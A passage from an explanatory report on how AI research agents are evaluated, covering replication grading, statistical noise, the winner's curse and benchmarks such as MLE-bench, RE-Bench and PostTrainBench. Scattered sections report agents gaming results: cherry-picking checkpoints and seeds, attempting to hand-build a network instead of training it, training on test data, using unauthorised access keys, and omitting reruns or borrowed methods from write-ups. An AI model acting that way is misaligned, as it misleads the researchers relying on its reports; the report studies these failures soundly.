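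As a partial check on the judge, Falck and colleagues selected 41 attempts in which it had put Faraday far ahead and asked human experts to compare them. The experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 attempts, while random choices would have given about 14. The judge's strong preferences therefore have some basis in what experts value. But these were the cases most favourable to Faraday, and the researchers acknowledge that the results cannot show whether people prefer its work on average.

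A small test with more computing power gave a result in the same direction. The agents had resources closer to those of the original experiments, and Faraday scored higher than Opus 4.8 on five of eight figures. That result could easily be chance, and the researchers had not properly checked their judge on tasks of this size.

All agents did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data covers older work more thoroughly and because newer experiments are harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, an agent may fill gaps in a famous paper from memory but be unable to do so for a new one.

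### A matching result from the wrong method

One of Replica's training tasks comes from a 2002 paper by Gers and colleagues. Its figure shows the output of LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences, after they have learned to generate a regular rectangular signal. Training failed at first in both Faraday's attempt and GPT-5.5's.

Faraday's coding assistant then tried to build the network by hand, which would have produced the right signal without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Working alone, GPT-5.5 chose starting weights and added training objectives to push the network towards the desired signal, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result.

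A grader that compared only the figures might accept both GPT-5.5's attempt and a hand-built network. The paper's claim is that the network can learn the signal, so a successful replication has to include the learning.

Matching a published number is still the easiest standard to apply consistently. *ReplicationBench* (2025), for example, turns astrophysics papers into tasks that can be graded objectively. This works well if the paper determines the answer. If the paper leaves room for several answers, the grader can reject an agent for a reasonable choice that differs from the paper's. It can also reward an agent that tries many settings and reports the result closest to the published value. In the study by Wang and colleagues, such an agent would have reported 2.70 kiloparsecs without any scientific reason to prefer that analysis. AutoExperiment makes this kind of selection harder by hiding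 the published results.

A rubric can give credit for the right method even when the result differs from the paper's, but a single total doesn't show where the points came from. In the invented example above, the agent passed all three Code Development requirements and failed everything else, which can't be seen from its score of 50%. Publishing separate scores for code, execution and results would fix this with no extra work.

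Following the same method is closer to what most researchers mean by replication, but it is the hardest standard to check. A paper's description may fit several methods equally well, and sometimes only its authors know which one they used. Falck and colleagues sent Faraday's work on four papers to their authors for comment. One found that the agent had followed an equation in the paper more closely, while other comments criticised needlessly complicated code and a test problem that was probably too easy. Such feedback is valuable, but authors cannot review thousands of attempts.

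When nobody can confirm the original method, an agent can still record its choices, vary the ones that seem important and report how much the result changes. From a range of 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, with the settings behind each value, a reader could see that the exact figure depends on the analysis, while the concentration of stars towards the galactic centre appeared in every run. Running twelve analyses of a star catalogue is practical, but if each analysis means training a neural network for a week, the agent also has to decide which few choices are worth testing.

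## Separating real improvement from random variation

An agent that has recovered every setting of an experiment may still get a different score each time it runs the code. If it then changes something and the score rises by half a point, it has to find out whether the change helped or the rise was random variation.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation in training comes from the random seed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, who trained the language model BERT 2,100 times on small datasets with the same hyperparameters. Scores differed substantially between seeds. The initial weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to this variation.

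Differences between training runs can overturn a conclusion. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer programs, withdraws a claim made in an earlier draft. After one training run, the model produced the intended click in none of 14 cases, and the draft presented this as a limit of the method. Five training runs with different random seeds produced the click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of cases.

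Fixing the seed does not always remove the variation. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. Over thousands of training updates, these tiny differences can grow enough to visibly change the score.

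Rounding also affects the language model that controls an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that agents vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token and the agent should in theory repeat itself exactly. The paper attributes this variation to rounding, parallel processing and the grouping of requests into batches. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and one early difference can lead to a different solution.

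A small test set adds uncertainty even if every run gives the same result. If a classifier gets 80% of 1,000 test examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Its score on another 1,000 examples from the same source could easily differ by one or two points.

### The best of ten equal runs

Suppose repeated runs have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation σ of 0.8 points. An agent tries ten changes, none of which has any effect, and reports the best score. On average, the best of n such runs exceeds their mean by

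κ × σ, where κ = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

φ(z) is the density of the standard normal distribution at z, Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from it is below z, and the integral covers all values of z. For ten runs κ is 1.54, so the best run leads by 1.54 × 0.8 ≈ 1.2 points even though nothing has improved. If the agent repeats the "best" version with a new seed, the lead will disappear on average.

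In practice some changes help, and then part of the lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true effects of the changes have a standard deviation of s, then

average lead of the best = κ × √(s² + σ²)

real share of that lead = s² / (s² + σ²)

If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of s = 0.6 points and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.8, the top scorer of ten is expected to beat the average by 1.54 points, of which only 0.55 are real. Statisticians call the other 0.99 points, which come from noise, the winner's curse.

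A lower score on fresh seeds is the usual sign of the winner's curse, but other things can also change scores. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares random search for reinforcement learning reward signals with CMA-ES, which searches mostly near its most successful candidates. With three seeds per task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random-search candidate scored 0.610. With ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which left the best scores at 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search. The winner's curse can explain the drops but not the rises. The fresh seeds may have suited some candidates better.

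### How many runs a small gain needs

Now suppose a new method really is better, by δ = 0.5 points. A researcher wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of runs she needs for each method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.25 ≈ 40.1

or 41 after rounding up. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level (for a two-sided test) and 80% power. Both methods together need 82 runs. A gain half as large would need four times as many, while a gain of one point would need only 11 per method.

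With a single run of each method, the worse one would come out ahead about a third of the time. Three runs of each would detect the half-point gain only about 12% of the time. Yet many studies of agents use only one or three runs. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that gains in this field are typically 1% to 3% and often lie within one standard deviation of the noise. In several of its experiments, different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was best. It recommends at least three seeds, and more when the expected gain is below 3%.

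Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If both methods use the same seeds, data order and data splits, some of the random variation affects both and cancels out in the difference between their scores. With a correlation of r between paired scores, the required number of runs per method falls from n to n × (1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 41 runs to 21. Using the same seed does not guarantee such a correlation, because a modified program may use its random numbers in a different order.

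The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the comparison before seeing any results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that agents usually inspect the data and try several analyses before settling on a hypothesis, so the usual statistical guarantees fail. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a practical safeguard. The agent first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. After the search, it reruns its best few configurations with fresh seeds and accepts only gains that exceed the noise by a set margin.

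### Validation scores and test scores in MLE-bench

An agent that develops a model usually can't see the test answers, so it sets aside part of the training data for validation, tries many solutions and submits the one with the highest validation score. That score is too high on average, partly because picking the highest score favors solutions whose scores were raised by chance (the winner's curse). The solutions may also overfit the validation data.

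MLE-bench lets researchers measure the difference. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built it in 2024 from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret, so the researchers made new splits of the public training data where necessary, usually holding out 10% for testing. An agent has 24 hours per competition and wins a medal if its test score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. In competitions with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%.

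The best agent on MLE-bench in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the benchmark's Kaggle competitions when it had one attempt at each. With eight attempts, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them, but identifying the winning attempt requires the test scores.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents' measured improvements are real, using MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench. The agents develop many solutions and score each by five-fold cross-validation. They train on four-fifths of the data, validate on the rest and repeat for each fifth. For the AIDE agent, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising over 24 hours, while the true medal rate levelled off and fell slightly.

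The researchers then gave the agents the test scores, which agents normally never see. When test scores guided both the search and the final choice, medal rates rose by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the search method. Most of this gain came from the final choice. Agents that searched with validation scores and used test scores only to pick their submission gained 9 to 13 points. Without test scores, agents had often found a better solution than the one they submitted. Submitting the three solutions with the highest validation scores, and counting the best of them, improved performance by about 10%.

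These figures probably overstate how much a better selection method could help. Test scores are noisy too, so the highest of many test scores is partly due to luck, and part of the gain would disappear on a second test set.

### Overfitting or unreliable evaluation

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers at Meta, revised this explanation in *AIRA2*. They suspected that the evaluation was unreliable, because each solution chose its own data split and reported its own score. A lucky split could make a poor solution look best. In some cases, a bug gave perfect validation scores on any data, and after that no real improvement could score higher.

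The AIRA2 agent uses a fixed evaluation. A separate program scores every solution on the same 10% of the labelled data, and another 10% is used only to choose the final solution. The agent never sees the answers for either part. Its developers tested this setup on 30 MLE-bench competitions and measured the percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human competitors that the agent beats.

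| Evaluation during the search | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| By the agent, with its own splits | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

These averages differ by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues report gains of 13.0 and 18.4 in their text. Without the fixed evaluation, running for 72 hours instead of 24 brought no improvement.

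The agent's test performance kept improving even when it made the final choice with the same data that had guided the search, and using the untouched 10% instead made little difference. Overfitting should have caused a decline, so this is good evidence that it was not the main problem, at least within 72 hours. The evidence that random noise was the main problem is weaker, because the fixed evaluation also removed bugs and opportunities to manipulate the score, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

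Better selection during the search can also help. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) extends AIRA-dojo, the software from the 2025 study, with a model that picks promising candidates. The average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the added model worked as an agent. Perfect selection would have given 0.748 if based on validation scores and 0.759 if based on test scores. These figures are close, so validation scores were a fairly good guide in this experiment.

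### MLE-bench in 2026

*ScienceFlow* (2026) calls MLE-bench the de facto standard for testing agents on machine-learning engineering. In April 2026, Disarray led the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, with medals in 77.8% of the competitions. It combines several models, and its developers acknowledge that it uses leaked test answers. The best entries without known leakage, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both scored 61.3%, mainly with Gemini 3 Pro.

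Some of the leaks are easy to exploit. In one competition, the agent has to predict whether strangers on the internet will grant a request for a free pizza, but one data field contains the giver's username when a request was granted. Chan and colleagues plan to correct such errors in a second version.

AIRA2's results cover only 30 competitions and are not directly comparable. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it won medals in 72.2% of attempts after 24 hours and had an average percentile rank of 81.5. The rival agent CobraAgent won medals more often (78.9%) but had a lower percentile rank (72.7), so which agent comes first depends on the measure. AIRA2 also used eight GPUs, while CobraAgent used one.

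Chan and colleagues ask developers to run each agent at least three times and report the standard error. The standard error is useful but can give a false impression of precision. Disarray's score on the 22 easiest competitions is 90.91% ± 0.00, which only means that it won 20 medals in every run.

### How uncertain a benchmark score is

A benchmark contains a sample of the tasks people might give an agent, and another sample would give a different score. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

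p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-5.3-Codex solved 26 of DeployBench's 51 tasks, or 51.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 13.7 points. Its lead over the next model is two tasks, or only 3.9 points. MLEvolve scored 61.3% on 75 competitions, with an interval of about ± 11 points. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 1.33 for that score, but this covers only variation between runs on the same competitions.

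Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs on the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection from SWE-bench. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The highest and lowest scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Publishing only its best run, 26.4%, would have raised the reported score by 2.5 points, close to the 2.2 points that the best-of-ten formula predicts.

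Scores vary more between runs when a benchmark has fewer tasks. On 51 tasks, an equally variable agent's score would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, or slightly more than two tasks, so a second run could easily erase a two-task lead.

An average can also hide how reliable an agent is. In the same scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. Repeated runs show such differences and make the average for the benchmark's tasks more precise, but they cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 51 tasks.

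### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail do not favour either agent. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on a share q of n tasks and their scores differ by d, the standard error of the difference is

√((q − d²)/n)

Suppose agent A solves 26 of 51 tasks and agent B solves 24. If A solves every task that B does, their results differ on only two tasks, and the standard error of the difference in their success rates is 2.7 percentage points. If A alone solves 14 tasks and B alone solves 12, the standard error is 10.0 points, about the same as if the agents had been tested on separate sets of tasks. Comparing agents task by task therefore reduces the standard error most when they tend to succeed on the same tasks.

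If agent A solves two more tasks than agent B, the lead is too small to show that A is better. When two equally good agents get different results on just two tasks, the same agent wins both half the time. Even if B solves nothing that A fails, A must solve six tasks that B fails to reach the 5% significance level, since the chance of a 6–0 result for either agent is 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%. Readers can do this calculation only if the benchmark publishes results for each task.

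### Do agents mistake noise for progress?

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for this mistake in the logs of existing agent runs. For two benchmarks, they could compare an agent's conclusion from an experiment with the logged result. Agents try to train a small language model faster in the nanoGPT speedrun and to improve a hardware design in Chip-Bench. The table shows how often an experiment really beat the best earlier result in the same run.

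| The agent's conclusion | nanoGPT speedrun | Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

In the speedrun, the agents' conclusions were somewhat informative, but about five out of six improvements they claimed were not real. Rerunning the same configuration changed the loss by more than most modifications did. The agents then built on these false gains in 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%). On Chip-Bench, experiments that the agent called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than experiments it had not commented on.

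The standard is strict, because an agent may correctly say that a result beats the version it just modified even if an earlier version was better still. The speedrun data also come from only eight runs, and a language model identified the agents' conclusions. These limits make the size of the error uncertain, but the strict standard alone is unlikely to explain so many false gains.

Some agents used random variation to raise their scores. In logs from PostTrainBench, Shi and colleagues found four cases in which GPT models broke the rules. In three of them, the agent repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and kept the best score. Repeating the experiment would have been good practice if the agent had reported the average.

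Hu and Tang tested what happens when a model repeatedly selects changes to itself. In each round, small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. When the models used the same 16 questions to compare versions in every round, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than on questions held back for checking. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

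*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also found that stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably lead to better instructions, and that false gains need not harm the final system much. Always keeping the best-scoring candidate produced an average improvement of 7.04 points over 30 runs, while a rule that demands stronger evidence as an agent tries more candidates averaged 2.35 points. The paper's own method reached 7.02 points. In one run, 3 of the 14 changes accepted by always keeping the best-scoring candidate were false, while all four changes accepted by the paper's method were real. An agent's record of what helped can therefore be unreliable even when its final result is good.

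A final test on new questions can correct the reported gain and takes fairly little compute. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about six points.

Repeating an experiment with more seeds makes its result more precise, but an agent has to try other datasets and models to find out how widely the result holds. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks with almost no human help. Even so, the human expert's main criticism of one of the two projects was that the agent had generalised from limited experiments.

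## Improving a model on a fixed compute budget

An open-ended tuning task has no single correct answer. The agent starts with a working program, such as a script that trains a language model, and tries to improve one metric before its budget runs out. MLE-bench ranks the agent's results against those of human competitors. Most tuning tasks never had many competitors, so researchers usually compare the agent's result with an expert's reference solution.

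### Scoring an improvement

Results come in different units, such as seconds, loss or win rate. To average them, researchers place each result on a scale between the starting solution and the reference:

normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting solution scores 0 and the reference scores 1. The formula also works when lower values are better, because both differences are then negative.

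An experiment that the company Prime Intellect ran in August 2026 provides realistic numbers. Its agents received a script that trains a model in 3,290 steps and tried to reduce that number. The best known entry in the public contest claimed 2,600 steps. An agent that got down to 2,945 would score

(2,945 − 3,290) / (2,600 − 3,290) = (−345) / (−690) = 0.5

The contest's own leaderboard lists the starting script at 3,250 steps, because Prime Intellect checks results differently. With that starting value, the same agent would score only 0.47.

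The choice of scale can matter much more. Suppose the starting program takes 100 minutes, the expert's takes 10 and the agent's takes 55. On a linear scale, the agent scores 0.5, although its program is less than twice as fast as the original and the expert's is ten times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, which measures speed in ratios, the agent scores log(100/55) / log(100/10) ≈ 0.26. Both scales are valid, but a reader needs to know which one a benchmark uses.

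A strong starting solution also leaves less room for improvement. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which agents had to speed up the training of an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the fastest known program, which takes 1.98 seconds, so the testers gave them an older one that takes 2.59 seconds. An agent that only rediscovered the faster program would cut the time by 24%.

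### RE-Bench in 2024

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, is the best-known early benchmark of this kind. It has seven tasks, called environments, each with a starting solution and one to six H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with one of the benchmark's creators, groups the tasks by whether the goal is a faster program, a lower loss or a higher win rate. The tasks include optimising GPU code, repairing a corrupted model and training a language model to answer questions.

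METR also had people attempt the tasks. According to the summary *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts*, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made measurable progress (a score above zero) in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

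The 32 hours could include several attempts, and only the best counted. For people, that was the best of four working days by different experts, so selection probably explains part of their gain. The fourfold lead at two hours may also be smaller than it sounds. If experts averaged a hypothetical 0.05 at that point because they had only just read the code, an agent scoring 0.2 would be four times as good but still far from the reference.

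Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one of them wrote faster GPU code than any expert. This helps explain their early lead, but not why they gained less than people did from additional hours, a question METR took up again in 2026.

### How much human spending an agent replaces

METR saw problems with benchmarks such as RE-Bench. Most had no human baseline, or only one for 8 or 40 hours of work. Agents might also solve textbook problems without being able to improve a program that experts had already optimised for years. In July 2026, METR therefore proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. People are the cheaper choice only above that budget.

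METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Since May 2024, participants have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two frequent participants told METR that a further 1% takes about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The human side of the comparison is then a straight line:

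human gain in % = dollars spent / 2,500

Suppose an agent finds a 1.2% speedup for $1,000 and nothing more after that. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, people would need to spend $3,000 for the same gain, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

Six models tried to improve the speedrun's 78th record, a program that takes 85.56 seconds. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* reports a limit of $10,000 per run and horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% (0.9 seconds) and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5% (1.3 seconds). METR estimates that people could have achieved the larger gain for about $3,750.

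The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the $2,500 for people covers only their labour. METR admits that its setup probably wasted computing time, since the agents had constant access to four machines with H100s, but argues that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically. The human cost is also a very rough estimate, based on two interviews and a language model's judgement of past contributions.

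METR also does not know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on NanoGPT. Its note describes the possible effect in opposite ways, as a horizon that is too short in one passage and as an overstated ability in another.

METR explains the expenditure horizon with a comparison to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, so few are left for a second run. People are slower but can reach higher. An agent that does better than a person for $1,000 therefore wouldn't necessarily get twice the gain if run twice. This would also explain the RE-Bench results, where agents led at first and then fell behind.

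### PostTrainBench

In PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026, the agent has to improve a language model rather than speed up an existing program. It receives a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to answer requests, and has to raise the model's score on one target test. Turning a base model into a useful assistant is called post-training, and companies put large teams and thousands of GPU-hours into it. The agent has one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, and it has to write the training program from scratch.

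Four small base models and seven tests give 28 combinations. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing a correct command for another program). Running all 28 combinations once costs up to $840 for the GPU, plus $600 to $750 in model fees for Claude Opus 4.6. Partly because of this cost, only the leading agents ran three times.

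In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train the model Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions, and it lost much of that time to a run that was too long. The run used about 203,000 examples and would have taken nearly 15 hours, but it stopped at a time limit after almost six. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file. The model went from solving none of the problems to solving 28.7% after the shorter run and 37.3% after another. A progress bar usually gives a fair estimate of the total time within minutes, so the agent could have saved several hours by checking it early and restarting.

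To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues give each one a weight of

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

and then scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The official models are the versions of the same four models that their developers trained to follow instructions. This weighting amounts to an average of normalised scores, because closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount to the total. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%, the base models 7.5% and the official models 51.1%, so on average the agent closed

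(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 0.36

or 36% of the gap. The table shows the best agents with the standard deviation over three runs. The last column leaves out function calling and is a recalculation from the published scores.

| Agent or model | Overall (%) | Function calling (%) | School mathematics (%) | Overall without function calling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 48.4 |
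| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2 ± 1.8 | 75.9 ± 17.8 | 41.0 ± 19.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode | 21.6 ± 1.1 | 62.8 ± 27.3 | 45.5 ± 22.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 21.4 ± 2.4 | 52.5 ± 40.8 | 55.9 ± 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 20.2 ± 2.4 | 31.1 ± 38.8 | 48.2 ± 12.1 | 19.4 |
| Base models, examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 19.4 |
| Base models, no examples | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 8.0 |

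The overall scores look fairly stable, but the scores on individual tests do not. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Two runs at 1.5% and one at 89.4% would produce almost exactly these figures. The agent apparently either solved the problem or achieved almost nothing, so there may have been no run that scored near the average. A researcher who can run the agent several times and test each model would get a much better result than the average suggests.

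In a few cases, agents beat the official models. They trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. On the science test, their best Gemma model scored 33% and Google's scored 31%, a difference that could be due to chance. The official models have to handle many tasks, including conversation, programming and several languages, while the agents could neglect everything except the target test. *Athanor* (2026) makes the same point about PostTrainBench, where agents produce a separate specialist model for every test. In *Athanor*, a team of agents works for days on a single general model.

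Some agents broke the rules by training on test questions, submitting models that someone else had already trained, or using access keys without permission. A language model checks for contaminated training data and swapped models, and any attempt it flags gets the base model's score.

### How much of the gain was formatting

On the multiple-choice science test, the untrained base models got 8.5% right, while random guessing would give 25%. Many of their answers must have been in a form that the scoring program could not use. When the prompt included a few solved examples, their overall score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training.

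Function calling was the exception. Examples in the prompt hardly helped there, but training helped a great deal. Function calling accounts for about a third of Opus 4.6's total improvement. The benchmark has since dropped this test. *RSI-Prime* (November 2026), a paper on training models to train other models, uses PostTrainBench v1.2, which has the other six tests and weights that match the old formula.

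The last column of the table applies the new weights to the March scores. GPT-5.4 moves from fourth place to first with 19.4%, and the untrained base models reach the same score when their prompts include examples. On these six tests, ten hours of training by an agent raised the score about as much as adding a few good examples to the prompt. The agents may still have taught the models more than formatting, since GPT-5.2's models did better at school mathematics than the base models with examples. Training also makes the examples unnecessary. But the matching scores suggest that an agent's improvement over a base model without examples is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. These results also mean that scores on v1.2 aren't comparable with the 23.2% from March.

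### When training leaves the model worse

By August 2026, the mechanics of post-training were no longer the main difficulty for agents, according to *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026). The paper examined 1,338 attempts, with an average of 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per attempt. Averaged over four base models, the submitted models beat the base on all seven tests. In one attempt at the school mathematics test, Claude Code raised the score from 10% to 65% within four hours, then spent its remaining effort adjusting the learning rate, the choice of examples and the number of epochs. The paper calls such agents reliable executors.

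*MMPostTrainBench* (October 2026) reports much less encouraging results. Its agents train a model to understand images, sound and video, and to repair software using images. In 52.1% of agent-task combinations, the average result was worse than that of the model the agent started with. Some submitted models also got worse at tasks the agent had not been working on, which PostTrainBench does not measure.

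According to the paper, additional sources of error include matching sound to pictures and locating events in time. Poor model selection made the results worse. Although agents had feedback from a development set, they sometimes submitted a model that was up to 5.38 percentage points behind the best one they had tested. An agent could avoid some of these losses by submitting the original model unless another clearly beats it.

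### Epoch AI's test with 3,000 GPU-hours

Ten hours on one GPU may be too little to develop a new training method. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, published in October.

The reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Epoch measured how much of SDPO's gain the agents achieved:

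share of the gain = (agent's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

By a generous count, Sol closed 35% of the gap in scores between the existing method and SDPO. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the better results. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods that Sol already had access to.

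Fable's method brought no improvement. Like Sol, Fable had repeated its runs, and it wrote in its log that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both described their methods in detail but said little about the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. A researcher who relied on the write-ups would have believed that both methods had worked.

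The result is good evidence that these two agents could not match SDPO with this budget. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with people, because no human researchers attempted the task under the same conditions. SDPO is also a published success, and ideas that use 3,000 GPU-hours and fail are rarely published. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A typical research team might also have achieved little.

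Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

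This seems to contradict the finding that agents are reliable executors. The results probably differ because the August study looked at agents carrying out strategies they had chosen themselves, such as training on a set of good examples, which have plenty of public code. SDPO was new, and an agent had to notice when its own version was wrong without knowing what a correct one would look like partway through. This resembles the problem of silent faults in research code.

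### Known recipes, search and new ideas

A high score on a tuning task can come from a recipe the model already knew, trying many settings, or a new idea, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

An agent may be reusing a known idea, which is hard to rule out because successful ideas spread quickly. METR (2026) points out that an idea for the NanoGPT speedrun may be in a model's training data through public code or a paper that mentions it. The Muon optimiser, a method for updating a model's weights, began in the speedrun and is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2. An agent that adds Muon to an old version of the program will get an impressive speedup that its developers could mistake for a discovery, though this hardly matters to a company that just wants a faster program.

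Search is also useful, and agents have an advantage because they can run experiments all night, but real gains from search are hard to separate from lucky runs. One fair control would be to give a simple random search over the obvious settings the same number of GPU-hours. If it does equally well, the agent's reasoning added little. Another would be to rerun the starting program as many times as the agent ran its variants and keep the best result. This would have shown how much of the gain in Epoch's test came from repetition.

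To show that a new idea caused a gain, someone has to remove the idea and check whether the gain disappears. Epoch's reviewers found that the mechanisms the agents described had little effect. In METR's speedrun test, the contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' changes usable, though many of them unoriginal. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues claim a larger success in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They report that agents at Anthropic, which proposed and tested their own ideas, outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This may not conflict with Epoch's result, because the agents worked on a different problem, and some well-defined problems may still have easy improvements left to find. But Anthropic was testing its own agents, so an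 independent replication would be useful.

Much of the work inside a company is more ordinary than inventing a method. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. These are OpenAI's internal estimates, and the tasks that staff hand over may change as the models improve.

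OpenRSI, a research group with partners at several American universities, has announced larger tests, with tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per run. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume, one run of the largest task costs $52,000 to $63,000. These budgets are closer to those of real model development, but few groups will be able to afford the repeated runs and controls needed to tell where a gain came from.

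## Why demonstrations look stronger than benchmark scores

Companies often publish demonstrations in which an agent completes a long piece of research engineering without obvious trouble, while the best model on DeployBench set up only half of the repositories. These results are compatible because one successful run shows that an agent can do a task under certain conditions, whereas a benchmark score estimates how often it does such tasks when the conditions are the same for every attempt.

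### Codex and the coloured stars

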